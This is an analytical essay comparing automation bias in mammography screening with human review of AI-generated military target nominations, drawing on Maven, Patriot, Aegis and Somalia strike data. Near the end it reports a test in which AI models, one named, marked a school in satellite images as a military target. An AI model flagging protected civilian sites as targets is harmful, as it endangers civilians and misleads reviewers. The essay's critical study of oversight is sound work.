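Time pressure does not always make people follow a machine more often. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert gave up a good estimate for a worse one from the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the errors larger. But these experts had already made their own estimates, whereas a reviewer who has no time to form an opinion before seeing the nomination has nothing to compare it with.

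A correct nomination is also harder to define than a correct diagnosis. Later tests usually establish whether a woman had cancer, even if her mammogram was difficult to interpret. Software can correctly detect a vehicle and still be wrong to nominate it as a target, for example if its passengers are civilians. Even a military building may be unlawful to attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The accuracy of the software's labels therefore can't be used as a measure of the accuracy of strikes.

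Radiologists found it hard to learn which cancers the software tended to miss, and target reviewers get worse feedback. A reviewer may see on the screen that a missile hit the right building without learning who was inside. People who assess the strike using the same intelligence that was used to plan it may also repeat any errors in that intelligence.

### An opponent who adapts

Unlike tumours, armies change their appearance to defeat new versions of the software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

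In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes an example from a training exercise he took part in. An AI system was searching hotel surveillance video for a man who had left by a side exit with his head down, wearing a simple disguise. The system gave the video of his exit a low priority and promoted other, higher-confidence matches. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the video and recognised him by his uneven walk. Talbert also cites reports of Chinese exercises in which decoy artillery drew strikes away from real weapons.

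A system's accuracy in one test may not last once an opponent has studied the system. Decoys also make the person and the machine more likely to fail together. In mammography, both miss the same tumours because some tumours are faint. A good decoy looks like a real weapon to both, so a reviewer who examines the image carefully may only become more confident in the wrong answer.

### The cost of each kind of error

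A display that suits a screening programme may be wrong for a targeting cell, because the errors have different consequences. In screening, a missed cancer can be fatal, while an unnecessary recall usually leads to more tests. In target review, approving a wrong nomination can kill people within minutes, but rejecting a correct one can also kill if it leaves a missile launcher in action. In one of Kunar's experiments, people missed 26% of cancers when the CAD cues appeared automatically and 32% when they could choose whether to use them. But they made false alarms on 30% of normal images with automatic cues and 17% with optional ones. A screening programme might accept the extra false alarms to find more cancers. If the same result held for targets, a commander who mainly wants to avoid striking civilians should prefer the optional cues.

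People also tend to blame harmful actions more than equally harmful failures to act, according to research cited in Kahn and colleagues' paper on the West Point cadets. This could make reviewers reluctant to approve a doubtful target, but it may have little effect on someone who sees approval as just passing an item to the next person.

### Which errors correspond

A reviewer who approves a wrong nomination resembles a radiologist who accepts a rating that is too high. A cancer that the software misses has two possible counterparts. In a search for enemy equipment, the literal counterpart is a launcher that the system failed to nominate. For someone deciding whether a strike should go ahead, the closest match is a civilian, school or other protected site that the system did not flag. That reviewer is looking for reasons to stop, much as a radiologist looks for reasons to recall, and the absence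 of a warning could be as falsely reassuring as the absence of a mark. This comparison is an inference from the structure of the two tasks, and none of the experiments with military targets tested it.

The comparison with mammography is close only if the targeting software looks for protected sites. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that targeting systems learn mainly to detect signs of a threat, and that emblems such as the red cross appear to be missing from their training data or treated as background. It adds that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers. If a system cannot recognise a red cross, the lack of a warning is no evidence that a site is not a hospital.

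An algorithm may also misclassify aid workers as soldiers, because they travel in convoys, use armoured vehicles and communicate by radio. A system could nominate an aid convoy and fail to flag its emblem. The reviewer would then have both a wrong rating and a missing warning, a combination that the mammography experiments did not isolate.

Software that checks for outdated intelligence, like the function Palantir added after the strike in Minab, would make target review more like mammography, because the absence of a warning would then be some evidence that a record is current. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have an outdated record, and that the software flags 7 of those and 5% of the others. About 0.3% of the unflagged targets would then have an outdated record, compared with 1% of all targets. A reviewer would be right to find this reassuring on average. But the three missed records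 would probably be the difficult ones, for example where the correction sits in a database that the software cannot search. In mammography, too, the absence of a mark was least informative in the cases where readers most needed help.

### How many wrong nominations a review lets through

The effect of a review depends on how many nominations are wrong and how many of those the reviewers reject. In the hypothetical examples below, a system makes 1,000 nominations and the reviewers approve all the correct ones.

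| Correct nominations | Wrong ones rejected | Wrong ones approved | All approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 90% | 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 70% | 80% | 60 | 760 | 7.9% |
| 70% | 20% | 240 | 940 | 25.5% |

If *p* is the share of nominations that are correct and *r* is the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, then:

share of approvals that are wrong = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]

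More accurate software does not guarantee fewer wrong approvals, because people may check less as the software improves. A review of earlier experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. However, checking would have to decline steeply to cancel the benefit. If software that is right 70% of the time nominates 1,000 targets, 300 are wrong, and reviewers who reject 80% of those approve 60. If the software is right 90% of the time, only 100 are wrong, so reviewers would have to reject fewer than 40% of them before the number of wrong approvals rose. If they rejected only 20%, they would approve 80.

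The share of approvals that are wrong can also mislead. If reviewers approved only half of the correct nominations in the first row, that share would nearly double to 4.3% (20 of 470), even though they approved the same 20 wrong nominations. Estimating the harm requires the number of wrong approvals as well as the percentage.

Taking *r* from a radiology study would be a mistake. The radiologists in Texas rejected 97.4% of CAD marks, but even the most experienced readers tested by Dratsch and colleagues chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures are so far apart that choosing one would largely decide the result, and neither measures the rejection of a wrong nomination. Readers could dismiss most CAD marks at a glance. A wrong category does not always change what happens to the patient, while approving a wrong nomination can lead directly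 to an attack. Sánchez cautions against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly even to ordinary radiology.

Target review probably doesn't have a single value of *r* either. Suppose that half of 100 wrong nominations are visible mistakes, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher, and half come from outdated records. If reviewers reject 90% of the visible mistakes and 10% of the others, they let through 50 errors, whereas a test using only visible mistakes would have predicted 10.

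### Whether both fields show the same bias

Jovchevski and colleagues treat automation bias as one phenomenon found in many fields. They cite the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues alongside a flight simulation and the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. In the simulation, an automated checklist prompted pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of the pilots who had a traditional checklist.

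In each of these examples, people followed a machine when other evidence contradicted it, which is a good reason to group them. But the people most at risk may differ between fields. Experience gave radiologists some protection from wrong ratings, whereas a later study of pilots, also cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found that experienced pilots made more omission errors. A military planner therefore can't assume from the radiology results that senior reviewers will be less prone to error.

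Jovchevski and colleagues also define automation bias narrowly, which weakens some comparisons with war. They count a mistake as automation bias only if the person had reasonable access to the contrary evidence and could have recognised it with the expertise expected in the job. They call the bias weak if the person never consulted that evidence, and strong if they considered it and followed the machine anyway. A radiologist has the mammogram on the screen, so the condition is usually met. It may not be met for a target reviewer whose system displays a conclusion without the intelligence behind it.

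Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of a case outside the definition of automation bias comes from reports about Israel's Lavender software. They argue that if analysts had only seconds and could not reasonably have verified a nomination, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. The distinction affects both who is responsible and how to prevent such deaths. Training analysts to be more sceptical would achieve little if their commanders gave them no time to act on their doubts.

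The argument depends on whether the analysts had so little time, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reports on this were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute the system's use to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. If so, people above the analyst still made the important decision. More generally, they argue that if an army's procedures order staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault.

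A time limit alone is not enough to distinguish misuse from bias, because a few seconds may be enough to confirm that a target is a tank but not that a person belongs to an armed group. It also matters whether the reviewer had access to the evidence.

### Alternatives that nobody sees

Talbert argues that concentrating on automation bias can lead armies to fix the wrong problem. In his account, a commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the machine's choice. In what he calls the triage trap, the system has already removed the other possibilities, and the commander can only approve the one that remains. Talbert contrasts the trap with the Patriot shootdowns, where the crews could see the contradictory information but gave it too little weight.

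Mammography offers little evidence about what happens when a system filters out possibilities before a person sees them, because CAD marks the image without hiding the rest of it. A reader who distrusts the software can search the image again. Even when newer software sorts the examinations, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, at least one radiologist reads each of them. If the software ranks a cancer too low and the reader misses it, the woman's later diagnosis can reveal the mistake. There may be no comparable evidence when a targeting system wrongly filters out a possibility.

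Talbert does not show that the triage trap causes more harm than automation bias. He relies on an exercise, public reports and an argument about incentives, and he does not count either kind of error. He also groups together two kinds of omission. A system may hide other enemy targets, in which case the commander may waste a weapon on a less important one. The commander may also kill civilians if the system hides another explanation of the same target, such as evidence that a supposed headquarters is now a school. This second omission is the same problem as the unflagged protected site, and it is a strong reason to worry about what a system leaves out, even though CAD experiments cannot measure the risk.

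### Several reviewers with the same information

Defenders of current practice point out that no single reviewer decides on a planned strike. Former officials described the usual steps in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Military lawyers examine the target list, and people check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone had requested such a comparison for the school in Minab.

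Several checks can remove far more errors than one, but only if they fail on different cases. If three reviewers each reject half of 100 wrong nominations and their mistakes are independent, only 12 or 13 errors get past all three. But if 50 of the nominations come from an outdated database that all three consult, each reviewer might catch the other 50 errors and none of those. Each still rejects half, but 50 errors get through. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target in Minab unless they compared current images with older ones.

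The evidence for double reading in mammography supports layered target review less strongly than it first seems to. A second radiologist can judge the same images without knowing what the first reader, whether a person or an AI system, decided. Talbert writes that in American practice the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike. However, the commander still starts from the analyst's conclusion.

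AI might also add a check that people lack. Lauren Spink of the non-profit Center for Civilians in Conflict sees it as a possible way for militaries to improve their record on civilian casualties, according to *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. Albergotti goes further and suggests that AI would probably not have made the mistake in Minab, because a closer comparison of images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible for software designed to look for such changes, but the argument does not apply to a system that only ranks the records it receives.

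### How the Army and Navy use similar machines

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that can track an aircraft or missile, classify it and fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares them to show how much an organisation can influence its members' reliance on a machine.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said crews trained by rote drill, with little practice in judgement, and the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given them confidence in it. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of the incidents destroyed a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. In some of the incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified aircraft.

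The Navy put more weight on human decisions. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track on an Aegis ship, and can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty. This scepticism about the machine did not amount to caution about firing, because the same manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response from the contact.

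The Navy's approach did not stop the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 and killing nearly 300 people. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending, although Aegis correctly showed it climbing.

These accidents cannot show which service had the better policy, because there were only a few, they happened in different wars, and the comparison does not include how many aircraft each system identified correctly. But the comparison makes it plausible that training and rules change how people use nearly identical machines. The strict reading order in the Texas mammography study may have had a similar effect.

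What an organisation rewards may matter as much as its training. Jovchevski and colleagues describe experiments by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for a different part of the task did not reduce these errors. A targeting cell that judges its staff mainly by decisions per hour could therefore get more errors from the same people and software.

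Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the Patriot comparison and the cadet experiment, argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that militaries could become better than companies at managing this risk because they have so much control over training, testing and procedures. But the Army had the same control over its Patriot crews and used it to make automatic engagement the default.

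## What it would take to measure target review as well

The mammography studies could count readers' mistakes because clinics recorded every decision, cancer registries later showed which women had the disease, and university researchers had access to both. In some studies, the same readers worked both with and without the software. Armed forces have parts of such a system, but outsiders cannot use them to work out how many wrong nominations reviewers reject.

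### Records of decisions and outcomes

A screening clinic records whether the reader recalled each woman. The equivalent in targeting is a log of every nomination, accepted or rejected, with the time of the decision and what the reviewer saw on the screen. Maven probably produces at least part of such a log, because CSIS describes analysts validating the software's labels inside the system. No such log is public, and *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that even the number of strikes Maven's algorithms aided in Iraq and Syria remains classified.

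A useful log would also have to include the machine's output, which was missing from the records behind the large American CAD studies.

Fenton and colleagues used cancer registries in their 2007 study, so a later diagnosis counted even if nobody suspected that the reader had missed anything. Target intelligence had no similar link between records for the school in Minab, where an analyst's note about the site never reached the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that the military reviewed the building again in later years but still did not update that database.

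Assessments after strikes are a poor substitute for a registry. US Africa Command (AFRICOM) announced that a 2018 strike in Somalia had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). AFRICOM also confirmed strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but found too little evidence to link them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* (UA.News) notes that the command did not say whether it had interviewed witnesses. A UN-led network had recorded 12 deaths in the area over the following three days, but its data cover ground fighting as well as air strikes and cannot show who was responsible for each death.

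Civilian casualty investigations depend heavily on outsiders noticing that something went wrong. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm, quotes a report in *Civilian Casualties* which found that the group's records were the basis for more than 70% of US internal inquiries into civilian deaths from air strikes in Syria and Iraq since 2014. A 2020 study cited by the Pulitzer Center found that most civilian casualty incidents since the September 11 attacks had not been investigated.

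The Pentagon's annual casualty report for 2025 accepted 153 civilian deaths in three incidents in Yemen, all of which Airwars had referred to the military. Airwars itself documented at least 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents (*The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). The official count has about two-thirds as many deaths but only a tenth as many incidents, which suggests that the Pentagon is much less likely to count smaller incidents.

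The West Point experiment is the closest equivalent in targeting to testing the same readers with and without CAD, but the cadets were not working analysts. The best-known result for Maven is the 18th Airborne Corps' comparison with the Iraq war targeting cell. It compared different people doing different tasks, and it covers output and staffing, not errors.

Outside researchers can study strikes only afterward, through local reports, satellite images and whatever documents become public. In 2023, The Intercept published a Pentagon investigation of civilian deaths from a drone strike in Africa, the first such investigation to become public. It examined the deaths of the woman and child in 2018 and concluded that the staff had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). An inquiry into one strike cannot establish how often a procedure fails, even if it establishes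 that people followed it.

Outsiders now have less information about US strikes in Somalia. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates in spring 2025, a pause it described as temporary. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports 124 strikes in 2025, and DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports at least 104 more by the end of November 2026.

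### Errors that nobody counts

Even a complete log of decisions would not show which ones were mistakes. The military has little reason to keep investigating a nomination that a reviewer rejects, so it may never discover that a supposed lorry was a missile launcher. If the reviewer approves the nomination, the strike may destroy the evidence of what the target was.

Suppose reviewers approve 900 of 1,000 nominations and reject 100, and later inquiries find 10 wrong approvals. If all 100 rejected nominations were wrong, the reviewers caught 100 of 110 wrong nominations, or 91%. If only 10 were wrong and 90 were real targets, the reviewers caught 10 of 20, or 50%. The inquiries may also have missed some wrong approvals. If there were actually 40, the two figures fall to 71% and 20%. The same records could mean that reviewers caught anywhere from 20% to 91% of wrong nominations.

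Cancer registries narrow this range in mammography because they cover the women whom readers did not recall. An army could do something similar by continuing to watch a random sample of rejected nominations and having a separate team re-examine a sample of approved ones with newer intelligence. This would take surveillance time, and it would miss any mistake in a source that both teams used.

The definition of an error can change too. Experts told The Intercept (2020) that looser targeting standards may lead the US military to count more dead civilians as combatants. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that when Amnesty International disputed AFRICOM's account of its strikes, the command said it had contradictory intelligence that it could not disclose. Outsiders cannot check that answer. The US military has confirmed 5 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars'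 *US Forces in Somalia* estimates between 91 and 167, and local sources allege between 244 and 407.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis by the journalist Namir Shabibi of American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The table uses his counts for the two years on either side of that date, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

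| | Two years before | Two years after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for about 19. This does not rule out that the software contributed to the increase, because one of Maven's purposes is to find more targets. A system that doubled the number of strikes without making any strike more dangerous would still double the deaths.

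Chance could account for the rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153). If the strikes are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The death counts are also uncertain. The two minimums add up to 104, but Airwars' low estimate for the whole campaign since 2007 is 91. Shabibi's count therefore seems to include weaker reports, or ones that Airwars assessed later.

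A larger problem is that the rules for strikes changed in March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, the military had needed near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians, and for most of the Obama years it could attack suspected al-Shabaab members only if they threatened the United States. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, the new directive allowed it to attack anyone it judged to be a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

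Looser rules alone could produce more strikes and more deaths per strike. Amnesty counted at least 35 strikes in 2017, more than the year before, and Maven can hardly have caused that increase. Comparing only the nine months before Maven with the period after it would remove part of this problem, but would leave few strikes to analyse. The rules may still have changed during that time, because nearly two years after the directive, AFRICOM would not say whether it was still in force.

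Secrecy about individual strikes further weakens the comparison. If Maven contributed to all 153 later strikes, about 20% of the strikes it contributed to harmed civilians. If it contributed to only a fifth of them, and the others harmed civilians as often as before, about 44% of the strikes it contributed to must have harmed civilians to produce the same total. The public data are consistent with both cases, and also with Maven having no effect.

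Fenton and colleagues' 2007 study of CAD was a before-and-after comparison too, but it had controls that the Somalia analysis lacks:

| | Mammography study | Somalia analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Where people used the software | All mammograms at six facilities, about 80% at a seventh | Classified |
| Comparison over the same years | 36 facilities that never adopted it | None |
| Changes in the cases | Adjusted for age, breast density and time since the last mammogram | No adjustment, and the rules on whom to attack changed |
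| Outcome | Diagnoses in cancer registries | Mostly local reports, many of them disputed |

Iraq and Syria could not serve as the comparison, because Maven arrived there in the same month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in the Iran war, which leaves hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed to the deaths and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it nearly impossible to isolate AI's role. He concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they are also not evidence that Maven increased harm.

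### A test with planted errors

An exercise can avoid most of these problems, because the people who run it know what each target is. They could mix wrong nominations with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones reviewers reject. Some should be visible mistakes, such as a lorry labelled as a launcher. Others should be outdated records that reviewers can correct only by looking at newer evidence, which has to be available.

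The organisers would randomly assign reviewers to two groups. One group would see the machine's label, score and ranking from the start. The other would first review the same place and intelligence without the machine's output, record a judgement, then see the output and make a final decision. If the first group rejected fewer planted errors, the likely reason would be that they saw the machine's output before forming their own judgement. The organisers should also count how many correct nominations each group rejects, since a group that rejected everything would catch every error.

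The number of planted errors depends on how large a difference the test needs to detect. Suppose that reviewers who judge first reject 80% of them and that seeing the output first lowers this to 60%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of decisions on planted errors in each group is:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

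The 1.96 comes from the significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 0.7 is the average of the two rejection rates. Detecting smaller effects takes far more decisions. A fall from 80% to 70% would take 294 decisions per group, and a fall from 80% to 75% would take 1,094.

The figure of 82 assumes that every decision is independent, as if 82 different people each judged one planted error. But a reviewer who trusts the software may accept most of the errors, so a tenth decision from that person adds less information than a first decision from someone new. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of planted errors per reviewer and ρ is how strongly one person's decisions resemble each other, from 0 to 1. With 10 errors per reviewer and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so each group needs 156 decisions, or 16 reviewers. With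 a ρ of 0.2, each group needs 23 reviewers.

Reviewers are also likely to find the same errors difficult. If everyone judged the same 10 errors, the result would depend heavily on which ones the organisers chose, much as the 2004 mammography comparison depended on five unmarked cancers. Drawing each reviewer's errors from a larger pool would reduce this problem.

The planted errors should also be rare, unlike the cancers in the 2004 test set. If 5% of the nominations are planted errors, each of the 32 reviewers would have to judge 200 nominations to see 10 planted errors. Together they would judge 6,400 nominations, which would take between six and seven hours at the 1,000 decisions an hour that the 18th Airborne Corps wants to reach.

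Realistic errors should not be hard to find. The research institute Vals AI gave 14 current AI models scenes whose contents it knew, including satellite images of Minab from 2024 and 2025, and asked them to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of the standard trials, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. The experiment tested only the models, but wrong answers like these would make better planted nominations than invented ones, because people may overlook the same details that misled the software.

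An exercise might still overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because they may suspect that some nominations are planted and they are not under the pressure of the first night of a war. Planting errors in a live operation would be too dangerous, because a reviewer who missed one could approve an attack on a real place.

### What official oversight covers

Since 2018, Congress has required the Pentagon to publish an annual report on civilian casualties. Few other countries have such a report. It covers outcomes, not the decisions that led to them, so it cannot show how many wrong nominations reviewers caught. Airwars says past editions were late, contained many errors and often faced accusations of undercounting.

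An April 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, came closer to addressing testing. It examined the Pentagon's wider plan to connect sensors and commanders, of which Maven is now a central part. CSIS reports that the auditors found no framework to guide the plan, no tracking of progress towards concrete goals, and limited awareness of lessons from earlier experiments. These findings are about the programme's management and do not cover how well people review its output.

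Hudson argues that the Pentagon is speeding up its strikes without any rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would help explain individual disasters, but it would not produce an error rate, because it would apply only after someone had recognised the harm. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments were discussing at the UN in November 2026, might not apply to Maven, because the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

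A required test before deployment would not be enough either. CAD did well in the early studies that won it approval and much worse in ordinary practice. An army that ran the planted-error test would still need logs and follow-up from real operations to find out whether its reviewers did as well in them as on the test.
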